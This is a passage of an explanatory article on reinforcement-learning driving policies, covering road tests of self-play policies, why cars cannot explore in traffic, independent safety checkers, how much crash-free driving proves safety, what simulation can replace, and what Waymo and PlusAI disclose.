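Road results for self-play policies are still scarce. Wang's group at Xiaomi has tested one in a small fleet of vehicles on a crowded city road. The policy, which served as DriveZero's teacher, takes object-level inputs, so the vehicles' own detection and mapping software had to supply them.

The group trained this version on scenes from its own driving logs, with the policy also controlling some of the surrounding vehicles. It also randomised the simulator heavily and mixed recorded outputs of the vehicles' real perception software into the training inputs. These recordings exposed the policy to the kinds of perception error that occur on real vehicles, which random noise may not reproduce.

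Self-play brought little benefit on the nuPlan benchmark. The group attributes this to nuPlan's IDM traffic, which doesn't reward natural interaction. It chose self-play for the road because scripted cars don't respond as real drivers do. This reasoning is plausible, but the group has published only a short description and a video of the road test. Sisask and colleagues have not yet run their policy on a real car in Tartu.

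| Test | Vehicle and setting | Speed | Supervision | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folkers and colleagues | Volkswagen Passat, parking lot | Up to 12 km/h in training | Not described | Five laps and three example manoeuvres |
| Osiński and colleagues | Full-size car, nine routes with traffic | 15 to 30 km/h | Safety driver | Share of distance without takeover, over 400 drives |
| CIRCLES | 100 cars, highway rush hour | Speed of the traffic | Trained drivers, who steered | Smoother flow and lower energy use |
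| Huang and colleagues | Ford van, two streets in Madison, Wisconsin | Capped at 15 km/h | Safety driver | 49 successes in 60 trials |
| Wang's group | Small fleet, crowded city road | Not stated | Not stated | Demonstration video |

### Why a car cannot explore in traffic

None of these simulator-trained policies learned to drive by trying random actions on the road. The Stanford car and Wayve's first car did, but both drove slowly and alone on a track or private road.

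Speed makes the difference. If a car turns its front wheels by an angle $\beta$ and holds them there, it moves sideways by roughly

$$y = \frac{v^2 \tan\beta}{2L}\,t^2$$

in the first moments. Suppose a random action turns the wheels by 5° in a car with $L = 2.7$ m, and the next lane is 1.5 m away. At 10 km/h the car takes 3.5 seconds to get there, so a safety driver has time to react. At 50 km/h it takes 0.7 seconds. A person who needs a second to respond is too late.

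The amount of exploration is also prohibitive. GIGAFLOW's cars were still leaving their lanes and crashing after a year's worth of driving.

A program that blocks dangerous actions can react faster than a person. *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave a DQN learner on a simulated highway a check that looks a short time ahead, and reports that this also made learning more efficient because the car spent no practice on obvious crashes. The check has to stay in place after training, though. In the lane-changing study by Krasowski and colleagues, agents trained with such a check crashed in about a quarter of their tests without it.

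A checking layer can protect a trained policy by rejecting unsafe paths before the car follows them. How much it helps depends on whether its failures are independent of the policy's. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous path once every 10,000 km, and the checker misses one dangerous path in 1,000. If the failures are independent, a dangerous path gets through once every 10 million km. But if a tenth of the dangerous proposals happen because the policy and checker share sensors that missed an object, the checker misses all of those too, and one gets through about every 100,000 km.

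Some checks on a driving policy are not fully independent of it. Wang's group tested a search that simulates up to 64 actions proposed by the policy for one second each and switches to the best if it clearly beats the default. This raised the average nuPlan score from 93.0 to 93.6. But the search ranks the actions with the policy's own critic, so when the critic misjudges a situation, both the policy and the search can choose badly.

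### How much driving proves a car safe

Suppose a car crashes on average once every $N$ km. The chance that it covers $n$ km without a crash is

$$P(\text{no crash}) = e^{-n/N}.$$

If a car crashes on average once every $N$ km, its chance of covering $n$ km without a crash falls to 5% when $n = N \ln 20$, almost exactly $3N$. So if a car covers $3N$ km without a crash, we can say with 95% confidence that its crash rate is below one in $N$ km.

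American drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles (160 million km) and one injury crash per 2 million miles (3.2 million km). The last column below assumes 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 40 km/h.

| Type of crash | Average for American drivers | Distance needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to the police | One per 829,000 km | 2.5 million km | 26 days |
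| Causing injury | One per 3.2 million km | 9.6 million km | 100 days |
| Fatal | One per 160 million km | 480 million km (300 million miles) | 14 years |

Even these distances are optimistic, because a good driver can fail the test by bad luck. A car exactly as safe as the average driver has a 5% chance of covering $3N$ km without a crash, a car twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. A single crash raises the required distance to about $4.7N$ km.

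Showing a modest improvement takes even more driving. A car with a fatal crash rate 20% below the human average would need to drive about $54N$ km, or 8.7 billion km, for an even chance of demonstrating the difference. This agrees with Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock's estimate, cited in *Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2019), that proving an automated driving system safe would take billions of kilometres on the road.

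The calculation also assumes that the driver and the mix of roads stay the same. Developers retrain often, and a retrained policy is strictly a new driver. They can carry over some confidence from the old version if the change is small, but the formula gives no way to measure how much. A crash-free record on dry city streets also proves little about driving in snow.

### What simulation can replace

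A simulator can avoid most of this driving by skipping the uneventful parts. The crash rate is a sum over the situations a car meets:

$$\text{crashes per km} = \sum_i f_i\, c_i$$

Here $f_i$ is how often situation $i$ arises per kilometre, and $c_i$ is the chance that the policy crashes in it. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 km, and the developers want to show that the policy crashes in fewer than one in 5,000 of these cases. By the same rule of three, they need 15,000 cut-ins without a crash. That would take 150 million km on the road, but only 42 hours of driving in a simulator if each cut-in takes ten seconds.

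Simulation can also test every new version of a policy on the same dangerous scenes, which no road test can do.

The frequencies $f_i$ still have to come from real roads, and a situation that nobody thought to include adds nothing to the sum, however often it happens. The crash chances $c_i$ are only as accurate as the simulated cars and people. If real drivers cut in more sharply than simulated ones, simulating a million more cut-ins will only make the wrong estimate more precise. Osiński and colleagues found this kind of problem on a small scale, when their simulated scores failed to predict which policies would drive well.

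Road driving therefore remains necessary, but instead of waiting for fatal crashes, developers can use it to check whether the simulator correctly predicts common events, such as how hard other drivers brake when the car merges. Agreement on common events is indirect evidence about rare ones. It is weaker than a long crash-free record, but developers can collect it in months.

### What companies disclose

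Companies with large fleets have said that they use reinforcement learning, but their statements don't measure what it contributes.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a company blog post from August, describes closed-loop simulation, where the other traffic reacts to the car, as essential for unlocking reinforcement learning. Waymo also describes a separate validation layer on board its cars. It checks every path the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and it draws on techniques that include reinforcement learning. Another program, the Waymo Critic, looks for bad driving in road and simulation data. (Despite its name, it is not the value network of an actor-critic method.)

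The remarks about simulation and the validation layer don't show how much of Waymo's driving policy comes from reinforcement learning. The 200 million miles (320 million km) reflect the performance of the whole system, including its lidar, radar, detailed maps and validation layer. That distance is two-thirds of what a fleet would need to drive without a fatal crash to pass the test above, and far more than is needed to measure injury crashes.

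PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* describes how the company extended self-play from cars on local streets to heavy self-driving trucks on highways, where interactions unfold over longer distances. At 100 km/h, a truck covers about 280 m in ten seconds, so it has to choose its lane well before an exit. PlusAI can make rare conflicts common in simulation, for example by ordering 60% of the simulated drivers to change lanes at the same moment. The company says one GPU can simulate millions of miles in an hour.

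The trucks' driving system, SuperDrive, also builds on more than 7 million miles of expert human driving. Its planner proposes several paths, and a separate layer called Guardrails checks that they avoid collisions and meet other basic constraints. PlusAI writes that SuperDrive's safety is "now moving beyond human capability" but gives no on-road crash or intervention rates to support this.
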